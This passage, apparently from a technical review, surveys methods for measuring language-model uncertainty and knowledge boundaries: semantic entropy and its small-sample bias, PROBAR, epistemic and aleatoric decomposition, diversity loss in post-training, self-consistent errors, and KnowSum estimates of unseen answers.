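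Predicting errors may not require repeated sampling. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compute a score from the token probabilities of a single response. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that draw many samples. But a single response cannot show what else the model might have said, and a researcher needs those alternatives to map the model's knowledge answer by answer.

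### Drawing varied answers from one model

Semantic entropy depends on independent sampling, in which the model answers each time without seeing its earlier answers. To avoid collecting the same common answers repeatedly, a researcher can instead ask for a list in one pass, or ask for one answer at a time and show the model all its earlier ones. Wen and colleagues combined the two methods by asking GPT-4 for a list and then asking for more.

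In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025), Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues compared the three approaches on five versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each problem has one right answer but several routes to it, so variety here means variety in the worked solutions. They aimed for five solutions per problem, except in the one-pass lists, whose length they left to the model. The table shows the range across the five models.

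| | Independent sampling | List in one pass | Asking again with earlier answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable solutions per problem | 4.2–5.0 | 2.3–3.9 | 4.2–5.0 |
| Average accuracy | 89–94% | 73–92% | 73–91% |
| Distinct word sequences | 33–48% | 66–73% | 60–70% |
| Distinct calculation steps | 31–48% | 56–65% | 56–80% |
| Different final answers per problem | 1.05–1.24 | 1.03–1.19 | 1.03–1.25 |

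Both alternatives gave more varied solutions than independent sampling on every model. Part of the gain for the one-pass lists may come from their shorter length, since a set of two or three solutions has less room for repetition than a set of five. Accuracy usually stayed close to that of independent sampling, but it sometimes dropped. For example, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 94% to 73% when it was given its earlier solutions. Some of these losses may reflect responses that the program could not read correctly.

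The result does not directly apply to questions with many correct answers. Different correct ways of solving a math problem lead to the same number, but naming another Australian animal requires knowledge of another animal.

Prompting for more variety also makes entropy harder to measure. If a model names Canberra in seven of ten independent samples, that count gives a rough estimate of Canberra's probability. But when the model lists Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne once each because the prompt asked for different answers, the counts don't show which one it is most likely to give.

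Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, found a way to get variety and still estimate the probabilities. As the model writes, their program scores each candidate token by how closely the text so far, with that token added, matches the meaning of an earlier answer. It then lowers the token's log probability:

log q(token) = log p(token) − λ × similarity to the closest earlier answer

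Here p is the model's own probability, q is the altered probability before rescaling, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The similarity score comes from an entailment model that Park and Cho adapted to judge unfinished sentences. Their method resembles the suppression that Wen and colleagues applied to LLaMA, but it steers a model away from its own answers. It also works on the meaning of a whole answer instead of its first token.

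The program then corrects for the steering by giving each answer a weight of p/q, its original probability divided by its steered probability. If steering raised an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, each appearance of that answer counts a quarter as much as an answer whose probability didn't change. On four question-answering benchmarks, the method found more semantic clusters than ordinary sampling did with the same number of samples, and its uncertainty estimates were as good as or better than those of the methods compared. The method needs the probabilities of candidate tokens at every step, so it can't be used with most black-box models.

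Alternative answers can also test a model's confidence. In *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ten possible answers to a question and turned them into multiple-choice questions. A small classifier estimated the model's confidence from its activations on the original question and on the multiple-choice versions. If the model was confident on the original but not on the multiple-choice versions, they treated its confidence as suspect. This improved detection of questions the model could not answer by 5.6% on one dataset and 4.9% on another.

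### Why small samples look too certain

Ten samples tend to make a model look more certain than it is. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over 30 others. Its true entropy is 1.63 nats. A typical set of ten samples would contain the main answer seven times and three of the others once each, which gives an estimate of only 0.94 nats. The other 27 answers contribute nothing to the estimate because they never appeared.

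McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found this bias when they compared small samples with sets of 100. To correct it, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from the few they have caught. The method counts the species seen exactly once, because if these make up many of the catches, there are probably more species still to find.

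For a language model, semantic clusters take the place of species. With n samples, k clusters and f₁ clusters seen only once, the Good–Turing method, which other researchers use to estimate facts that a model never states, puts the share of the total probability that the sample has covered at

C = 1 − f₁/n

and dividing k by C gives an estimate of the total number of clusters, kn/(n − f₁). The 7-2-1 split has one cluster seen once, so C is 0.9 and the estimated number of clusters is 3.3. An entropy formula by the statisticians Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen then uses C to adjust each cluster's share p:

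H = −Σ C·p ln(C·p) / [1 − (1 − C·p)ⁿ]

Multiplying by C reserves some probability for clusters that have not appeared. The denominator is the probability that a cluster of that size would appear at least once in n samples. Dividing by it gives more weight to rare clusters, to account for similar ones that the sample missed. The entropy estimate for the 7-2-1 split rises from 0.80 to about 1.00 nats. The estimate for the sample from the invented model with 31 answers rises from 0.94 to 1.43, much closer to the true 1.63, although the estimated number of clusters is still only 5.7.

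The Good–Turing estimate fails when all the samples differ, because it divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with a second estimate, based on how strongly the answers in each pair entail each other. With ten samples, their combined estimate had the smallest average squared error of three estimators in all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. They also found that the estimated number of clusters, used alone, flagged wrong answers better than semantic entropy did.

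Another repair uses the probability that the sampled answers don't account for. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that semantic entropy discards this information when it rescales the cluster probabilities to sum to one. In their example, the question is whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. Five sampled answers form four clusters, and two hypothetical models assign them different probabilities.

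| Cluster | Model A | Model B | Either model after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Queen Elizabeth II | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Edward VIII | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Not sampled | 0.20 | 0.60 | (discarded) |

Both models have a semantic entropy of about 1.55 bits, even though model B would usually give an answer outside the sample. Evidential semantic entropy keeps the unsampled probability and divides it equally among all the possible meanings, including one for "some other answer". It also splits the probability of "Queen Elizabeth" between Elizabeth II and another Elizabeth, since the answer could mean either. The entropy is then 1.83 bits for model A and 2.20 for model B.

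Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the method with five samples per question on ten models and four datasets. It outperformed each of seven other methods in significantly more than half of the 40 model-dataset combinations, but the margins could be small. For the largest model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, AUROC was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary semantic entropy. The method can also give a nonzero uncertainty score when every sample agrees. When asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, Falcon answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins, with a semantic entropy of 0. The evidential version gave 0.47 bits because the sampled answers covered only about 80% of the probability. But it also gave 0.28 for a correct answer about albedo.

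The repair by McCabe and colleagues works on a black-box model, while the evidential version needs the probability of each whole answer. The evidential version also suits only short answers, because a long answer has such a small probability that nearly all of the total probability would count as unsampled.

### Searching for the boundary with new questions

These methods measure a model's uncertainty about questions they are given. Knowledge Boundary Discovery, Wang and Lu's system for sorting questions into answerable and unanswerable ones, also writes the questions. GLM-4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, writes a question, and a smaller target model answers it. The system computes the entropy of the response from the target's token probabilities and uses it to choose what to ask next. GLM-4-9B never answers the questions, so the limits the system finds should be the target's.

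The system learns by reinforcement, trying different questions and coming to favour those that earn a reward. The reward is the size of the change in entropy between one response and the next. A large change suggests that the two questions fell on opposite sides of the boundary. The system sometimes picks a question at random to reach topics it has not tried. A question counts as within the target's knowledge if the response has an entropy of 40 or less, and as beyond it if the entropy is 170 or more.

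Wang and Lu's targets were three small models, ChatGLM2-6B, ChatGLM3-6B and LLaMA 7B-Chat. Over more than 2,000 responses, the entropies formed two peaks, with only about 20% between the thresholds. Wang and Lu also tested entropy on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions written by people. Entropy had the best combined score on each set, between 66.6% and 70.2%, while the best other method scored between 61.5% and 63.1%. Human experts reached questions the target could answer confidently faster than the system did, while asking random questions from a popular science book did not reach that point within 50 rounds.

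The two peaks are weaker evidence of a knowledge boundary than they look. This entropy measures uncertainty about tokens, not meanings, so it rises when the model could phrase the same answer in two ways. It also appears to grow with the length of the answer. A single choice among 32,000 tokens has at most about 15 bits of entropy, so values such as 170 must be totals over many tokens. A long answer can therefore have high entropy even if the model is fairly sure of every sentence.

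The published examples fit this reading. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" scored 26.63 and counts as within the target's knowledge, although the sorting rule does not check whether the answer was right. "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" scored 205.71 and "Are there limits to human creativity?" scored 211.29, so both count as beyond the target's knowledge, but they are open-ended questions that invite long answers. The third example classed as beyond its knowledge is about what sort of life exists at the centre of the cosmos, which nobody knows. None of these three examples identifies a fact that people know and the target lacks.

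### The assumption of one correct answer

Treating disagreement as a sign of ignorance makes most sense when a question has exactly one correct answer, because the split then limits how many samples can be right. If ten samples split 7-2-1 among three incompatible answers, at least three samples must be wrong, and if all ten disagree, at least nine must be. If the question has several correct answers, the same samples may all be right.

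Researchers who measure how much a model's answers vary often have to work around questions with more than one right answer. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to check biographies written by GPT-4, but when they resampled a sentence, it might describe the person's family one time and profession the next, and both versions could be true. They therefore broke each biography into single claims, wrote narrow questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of GPT-4's answers to those questions. Arana and colleagues included prompts with a vast number of right answers, such as a request for three colours in a set format. Their program recorded only whether the format was correct.

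Researchers disagree about what the entropy of a model's answers measures. Arana and colleagues treat varied answers as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model does not know. Park and Cho say semantic entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that would remain with full knowledge, and they use a separate measure for gaps in knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues do not distinguish the two.

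Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, propose ruling out unclear questions first. "Who played Spiderman?" has several right answers because there are several films, and a model should ask which one the user means. They argue that the spread of answers reflects the model's own limits only once the question is clear. This works for the Spiderman question, but a request to name a land animal unique to Australia is clear and still has many correct answers.

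## The view that varied answers can be right and repeated answers wrong

Suppose a model is asked to name a land animal unique to Australia, and ten independent samples give ten different correct answers. The semantic entropy is then about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, and a system that treats disagreement as a sign of error would reject all ten answers. If another model names the echidna ten times, its entropy is 0, and the same system would accept a wrong answer.

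The variation among the ten correct answers is aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the model had complete information about Australian wildlife. If a model's answers conflict on whether echidnas live in New Guinea, the uncertainty is epistemic, and better training data could reduce it. Semantic entropy rises with both kinds, so a high value could come from either.

### Judging answers instead of comparing them

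One way around the problem is to check whether each sampled answer is right, instead of whether the answers agree. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, argue for this using the question "What is a date?", where "date" can mean a calendar day, a romantic meeting or a fruit. They imagine two models whose answers vary equally, as measured by semantic entropy. The first model's answers each fit some meaning of the word, while the second's include bad ones. A third imagined model mostly repeats one nonsensical answer, and its low entropy makes it look more reliable than the other two.

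Their measure, PROBAR, estimates the probability that a model's answer is adequate, meaning that it fits at least one reasonable reading of the question:

PROBAR = (1/N) × Σ [the judge accepts answer n]

PROBAR is the share of the N sampled answers that a judge accepts. The bracket is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if not. Ten different correct animals score 1, ten echidnas score 0, and seven koalas with three echidnas score 0.7.

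Ilia and Aziz tested PROBAR on four of Meta's OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using ten samples per prompt. They measured how well the score predicted whether the model's chosen answer, usually the one from greedy decoding, was right. On questions about short passages, PROBAR generally had a higher AUROC than entropy, semantic entropy and a version of P(True), whether the questions had several plausible answers or only one. For the single-answer questions, they credit PROBAR with detecting wrong answers that a model repeats. PROBAR also did best when the models had to continue a passage by one word, which usually leaves many good options.

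The results were closer on 1,070 ambiguous trivia questions, where PROBAR did best for every model except OPT-13B. The models' answers to these questions differed mainly in wording, so there were few differences in meaning that semantic entropy could wrongly count as errors.

The comparison may understate how useful semantic entropy is. Ilia and Aziz divided the entropy by its maximum possible value for the number of clusters found, so a model that splits evenly between two answers looks as uncertain as one that gives ten different answers. McCabe and colleagues found that the number of clusters is a good sign of error, and this division removes much of that information.

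PROBAR's scores also depend on the judge's accuracy. On passage questions, a language model judge that could read the passage agreed with human labels about 76% of the time. On trivia questions, the judge had only its own memory, and Ilia and Aziz did not compare its verdicts with human labels. A judge that wrongly believes echidnas live only in Australia would give a perfect score to ten answers of "echidna".

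PROBAR can't measure how many answers a model knows, even with a perfect judge. A model that names the koala ten times scores 1, and so does a model that names ten different correct animals. PROBAR shows how often a model's answer will be right, so a researcher who wants to map the model's knowledge also has to count the distinct right answers.

### Measuring ignorance when several answers are right

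Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define epistemic uncertainty so that it accounts for every right answer. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with a reference distribution, p*, which gives each right answer a share of the probability. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

CE is the cross-entropy. H(p*) is the entropy of the reference distribution and measures aleatoric uncertainty. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures epistemic uncertainty:

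KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the model gives too little probability to answers that p* includes.

To estimate p*, Tomov and colleagues counted how often English Wikipedia states each answer. One of their questions asks for a component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. They found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives shares of 35%, 36% and 29%. The table compares this reference with three invented models.

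| Model's answers | Entropy | KL(p* ‖ p) | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat 35%, fuel 36%, oxygen 29% | 1.09 | 0 | 100% |
| Heat 98%, fuel 1%, oxygen 1% | 0.11 | 1.91 | 100% |
| Three wrong answers at 32.3% each, three right ones at 1% each | 1.23 | 3.51 | 3% |

The model that matches the reference and the model that is nearly always wrong have similar entropies but very different KL divergences. The last column shows what PROBAR would estimate with a perfect judge, and it does not distinguish the model that matches the reference from the one that nearly always says "heat".

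Tomov and colleagues also prove why entropy works on questions with one right answer, where the epistemic uncertainty is −ln p(right answer). If a model spreads its probability evenly over ten answers, the right one gets at most 10%, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. High entropy therefore guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. A model with low entropy may still give a wrong answer high probability, but a model that performs well on average can't do this very often, so its answer is usually right when its entropy is low.

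Neither result holds when a question may have several right answers. For the same even spread over ten animals, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 if all ten are right and equally common in the reference, but 2.30 nats if only one is right. The model's answers are identical either way, so no formula can distinguish the two cases without outside information about which answers are right.

The same problem affects ensembles, in which researchers ask several models and treat disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. If three models are each certain of a different animal, they disagree as much as possible. Yet all three animals may be right, and the average of the three models may match the reference exactly.

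### How the existing measures performed

Tomov and colleagues built reference distributions for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from the AmbigQA dataset. They reworded the questions to ask for a single answer, searched Wikipedia for passages that contained both the answer and a keyword from the question, and had a language model check that each passage stated the fact. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, whose questions have one answer.

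They tested three families of methods on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. One family uses the model's output distribution, another uses classifiers or similar programs trained on its activations, and the third uses an ensemble of the three models. The score is the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by epistemic uncertainty, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range across the six models.

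| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Small neural network trained on activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement within the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method did worse when questions had several right answers, and on MAQA, ensemble disagreement did no better than guessing. The methods did somewhat better on AmbigQA, where many questions have one dominant answer. On the questions with the widest spread of right answers, several methods scored below 0.5. For those questions, a model with low entropy is probably leaving out right answers, so low entropy is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

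The difference between the two kinds of question grew with model size. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the right answers and produce arbitrary ones, so their high entropy comes from ignorance. When a larger model's answers vary, it is more likely to be because several are right.

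### Whether Wikipedia counts are the right standard

These scores assume that a well-informed model's distribution should match the Wikipedia counts. Two results give this assumption some support. Tomov and colleagues repeated the counts in two large collections of training text, RedPajama and the Pile, and obtained similar distributions and scores. The models also came closer to the reference distribution when the facts appeared more often in Wikipedia, as expected if they learn from such counts.

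However, how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often a knowledgeable person would name it. Someone who knows all three parts of the fire triangle could say "heat" every time without being ignorant of the other two. In the example above, a model that always answers "heat" has an epistemic uncertainty of 1.91 nats, although it is always right. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as training data grows without limit.

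Tomov and colleagues also discarded any question with a right answer that their Wikipedia search never found. This avoids errors from failed searches, but it removes some of the most useful questions, because obscure answers are the ones a model is most likely not to know.

The near-random scores therefore show that existing measures cannot predict how far a model departs from Wikipedia's frequencies. Ilia and Aziz tested whether the measures predict wrong answers, and these scores do not show that the measures fail at that. The theoretical argument is stronger because it holds whatever standard a researcher uses for p*.

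### Testing whether one answer changes the next

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method for questions with several right answers. They put an answer into the prompt and measure how the model responds, rather than only sampling its answers. Tomov and colleagues describe this iterative prompting as assuming that a model is less likely to be swayed by a wrong answer in its prompt if it knows the right one.

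In the version they ran, Tomov and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that a given answer is possible, then ask the question again. They compare the probability of each answer with and without this hint. They combine the changes into the mutual information, which is zero if the hint makes no difference and grows as the next answer depends more on it.

Suppose two models each name the koala half the time and the quokka half the time. After seeing either animal in the prompt, one model still splits evenly between them. Its mutual information is 0, as expected if it has learned both answers and picks one at random. The other model repeats whichever animal it has just seen 90% of the time. Its mutual information is about 0.37 nats, which suggests that it was guessing and that the prompt influenced its answer. Both models' original answers had the same entropy, so the extra prompt provides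 information that sampling alone does not.

The method works only if a model's reaction to the hint depends on what it knows. But the hint might change the answer of a model that knows both animals well, either because the model repeats the koala out of deference to the user or because it takes the prompt as a request for another animal. Tomov and colleagues call the method's assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models respond when a prompt contradicts what they have learnt.

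In tests by Tomov and colleagues, iterative prompting scored between 0.69 and 0.90 on TriviaQA but only between 0.53 and 0.60 on MAQA, about the same as semantic entropy. Their definition of epistemic uncertainty may explain part of this poor result. A model that always says "heat", whatever the prompt suggests, has a mutual information of zero, but they would treat it as highly uncertain because it never says "fuel" or "oxygen". They also used only ten samples for iterative prompting, compared with 30 for semantic entropy.

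### Why a model may repeat one of many answers it knows

Low entropy can mislead as well. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruction-tuned models fell to zero on most questions, even when there were several right answers. The base versions of the same models, trained only to predict text, gave more varied answers.

The difference comes from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into an assistant. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses. They then train it on pairs of responses that a person or another model has ranked, and may add reinforcement learning that rewards good results.

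Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to the people who rate responses. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from a dataset of human ratings, choosing pairs with the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the response that a base model considered more probable more helpful. Zhang and colleagues call this preference for familiar text typicality bias. If α is the strength of the bias and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model, the ideal result of preference training is

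π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^γ × exp(r(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here π_base(y) is the base model's probability for answer y, π(y) is its probability after training, and r(y) is the answer's real quality. When all the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and cancels. This leaves the base model's distribution raised to the power γ, which is greater than one and has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. With γ = 2, the koala in the opening example rises from 70.5% to 87.9% and the numbat falls from 3.5% to 0.2%, although the model has learnt nothing new about either animal.

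Typicality bias in preference data cannot fully explain the narrowing, because much of it happens before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, at successive stages of training. Its diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data. They compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks with 16 responses per prompt. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

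| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learnt from the reasoning of just two other models, which may explain its large early loss of variety. Turning off its reasoning did not restore it.

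Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the Think version 93%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured variety among correct responses only. On a set of instructions with checkable rules, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. On a set of programming tasks, only 38% remained. When a post-trained model repeats itself, it may have become more accurate, or it may have stopped giving other answers that are just as good.

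Models also repeat themselves when the prompt supplies all the options, so missing knowledge cannot be the reason. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a task called for equally likely options, more than 94% of calls produced the same one. On some tasks the gap between the logits was greater than 14. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes an option about 1.2 million times less likely than the top one, so repeated sampling would almost never produce it.

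Changing the prompt can correct much of this. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string and use it to make the choice, for example by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after division by the number of options. When GPT-4o chose among three options, this method reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its choices and the target distribution from 0.061 to 0.007, where zero is a perfect match.

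Prompts can also bring out facts that a model knows but rarely gives as its single answer. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked models to name a US state, they mostly got the same few answers, such as California and Texas. They then asked for several answers at once, each with a probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. On 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, this produced a wider range of right answers than the other prompts they tried, and nearly all the answers were still correct.

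Asking the model for probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for every answer on a set of simple questions. With up to 100 answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain request covered 92.4% of the right answers and verbalized sampling covered 93.8%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.8% and 87.2%. A single answer covered only 6.1%. For a question like the one about Australian animals, asking for a list therefore shows much more of what a post-trained model knows than repeatedly asking for one animal.

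### Errors that a model repeats

A repeated answer can also be wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer from greedy decoding a self-consistent error if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. They counted these errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

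The sampling temperature, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.5, affects how many errors count as self-consistent. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong one-token answer 90% of the time and the right one 10%. All 15 samples would be wrong in about 21% of trials. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 98.8%, and all 15 would be wrong in about 83% of trials. Some self-consistent errors may therefore occur on questions that the model would sometimes answer correctly at a higher temperature.

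Tan and colleagues then tested how well different methods separate right answers from each kind of error. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
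| The same, combined with a classifier on a second model's activations | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The low scores for semantic entropy follow largely from the definition of a self-consistent error, which has almost no entropy. Some right answers have a little more, so the method ranks many of these errors as safer than right answers. The drop for the other methods is more informative, because they do not compare samples. P(True) does worse on self-consistent errors for every model and dataset, which suggests that a model that repeats a wrong answer also tends to assign it a higher probability of being true. The classifier does best of the single-model methods, but its AUROC on these errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when Tan and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other.

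The paper does not establish why models make these errors, but suggests common misconceptions in the training text or biases from post-training as possible causes. Misconceptions in shared training text would tend to affect many models, yet most of the errors were specific to one. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model's activations therefore help a classifier detect these errors. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding activations from Llama-3.1-70B raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. Even Llama-3.2-3B, which is less than half the size of Qwen2.5-7B, raised it to 0.845.

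## The view that a model knows more than it says

Wen and colleagues count a right answer that GPT-4 omitted as beyond its knowledge boundary. Other researchers think a model's answers understate what it knows. Some use the answers a model gives only once or twice to estimate how many more it would give if someone kept asking. Others look in a model's activations for signs that it can tell a right answer from wrong ones, even when it never gives the right one.

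### Estimating unseen answers from rare ones

McCabe and colleagues borrowed a species-counting method from ecology to correct entropy estimates. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces KnowSum, a method that uses the same idea to estimate how many right answers a model has yet to give.

1. **Generate.** Put the same prompt to a model many times. Li and colleagues planned 30,000 requests for 20 mathematical theorems each and 3,000 requests for 50 human diseases each, at a temperature of 1.
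2. **Verify.** Discard any answer that outside sources do not confirm. A theorem had to match an entry in Wikipedia, ProofWiki or MathSciNet, a database of mathematical papers. A disease had to match the Disease Ontology, a catalogue of diseases.
3. **Cluster.** Merge different names for the same thing, such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem".
4. **Count.** Record how many items appeared exactly once (n₁), exactly twice (n₂) and so on.
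5. **Extrapolate.** Use these counts to estimate how many new items would appear in t times as many further requests.

The last step rests on a short calculation. Suppose a theorem turns up λ times on average in the first batch of requests. The probability that it is missing from that batch but appears in the next t batches is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)). Writing the second factor as a power series gives

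e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)) = t × P(seen once) − t² × P(seen twice) + t³ × P(seen three times) − …

Summing over all theorems turns the probabilities into expected counts, so the number of unseen theorems is about t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …. The number of theorems that appear only a few times in the sample therefore indicates how many more would appear in a slightly larger one.

When t is greater than one, the powers of t grow so fast that chance variation in the counts swamps the estimate. The smoothed Good–Turing estimator, which KnowSum uses, stops after k terms and shrinks each one:

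unseen = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + hₖnₖ, where hₛ = −(−t)ˢ × P(Bin(k, 1/(t+1)) ≥ s)

Bin(k, 1/(t+1)) is the number of successes in k independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/(t+1).

Suppose a model has named 86 theorems, 40 of them once, 16 twice and 30 more often. Setting t = 1 asks how many new theorems a second batch of the same size would add. With k = 2, the probabilities are those of tossing a fair coin twice, which gives at least one head 75% of the time and two heads 25% of the time. The estimate is

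0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 16 = 30 − 4 = 26

The estimated total is then 86 + 26 = 112 theorems, of which the model has named 77%.

Li and colleagues set t at 100 and tested nine models. The table shows their results for items with "theorem" in the name and for all human diseases.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
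| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

Seven of the nine models had named more than half of the theorems they were estimated to know. The share was often lower for diseases, and Llama 3 70B had named less than a quarter of the diseases it was estimated to know. Counting unseen items also changed how some models ranked. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues find this ranking more believable because GPT-4o was trained on more text.

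### Whether the totals measure knowledge

Li and colleagues tested the estimator by using a half, a third or a quarter of their responses as the sample and predicting how many new theorems the rest would contain. Over 100 random splits, the predictions closely matched the true counts. However, these tests only reach t = 3, where a quarter of the responses is used to predict the other three quarters, which is three times the sample. The published totals use t = 100, more than 30 times further.

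They chose 100 because the estimates stopped rising at around t = 80. But the formula levels off for any data, so this doesn't show that the models had nearly run out of theorems. As t grows with k fixed, each weight hₛ approaches a constant. In the example with k = 2, the estimate approaches 2 × 40 − 16 = 64. It is 63 at t = 100 and cannot pass 64, even if the model knows thousands more theorems.

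At t = 100, the estimate also depends heavily on a few counts. Li and colleagues used k = 8 for both GPT models, which gives

unseen ≈ 7.7n₁ − 26.4n₂ + 52.4n₃ − 65.2n₄ + …

If one theorem had appeared four times instead of three, the estimate would be about 118 lower. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 is 125, so one extra mention could remove nearly all of that lead.

Some of the totals contradict each other. Li and colleagues made a second count that included lemmas, laws, conjectures and other named results as well as theorems. Its total can't be smaller than the total for theorems alone, yet DeepSeek-V3's estimate falls from 241 to 203, and Gemini's falls from 515 to 478. For Qwen2.5, the method predicts 95 unseen diseases of particular body parts but no unseen diseases overall.

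The comparison between Claude and Llama is also hard to accept as a measure of knowledge. KnowSum's estimate is 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for the three-billion-parameter Llama. Part of the difference may come from unequal numbers of requests. Li and colleagues state that every model received 30,000 requests for theorems, but the counts in their appendix suggest that Claude received about 5,000. Its most frequent theorem appears 5,008 times, and three others appear exactly 4,994 times each. Each of these four theorems makes up about 5% of Claude's valid answers, as expected if it appeared in nearly every list of 20. The disease counts likewise suggest about 1,100 requests instead of 3,000.

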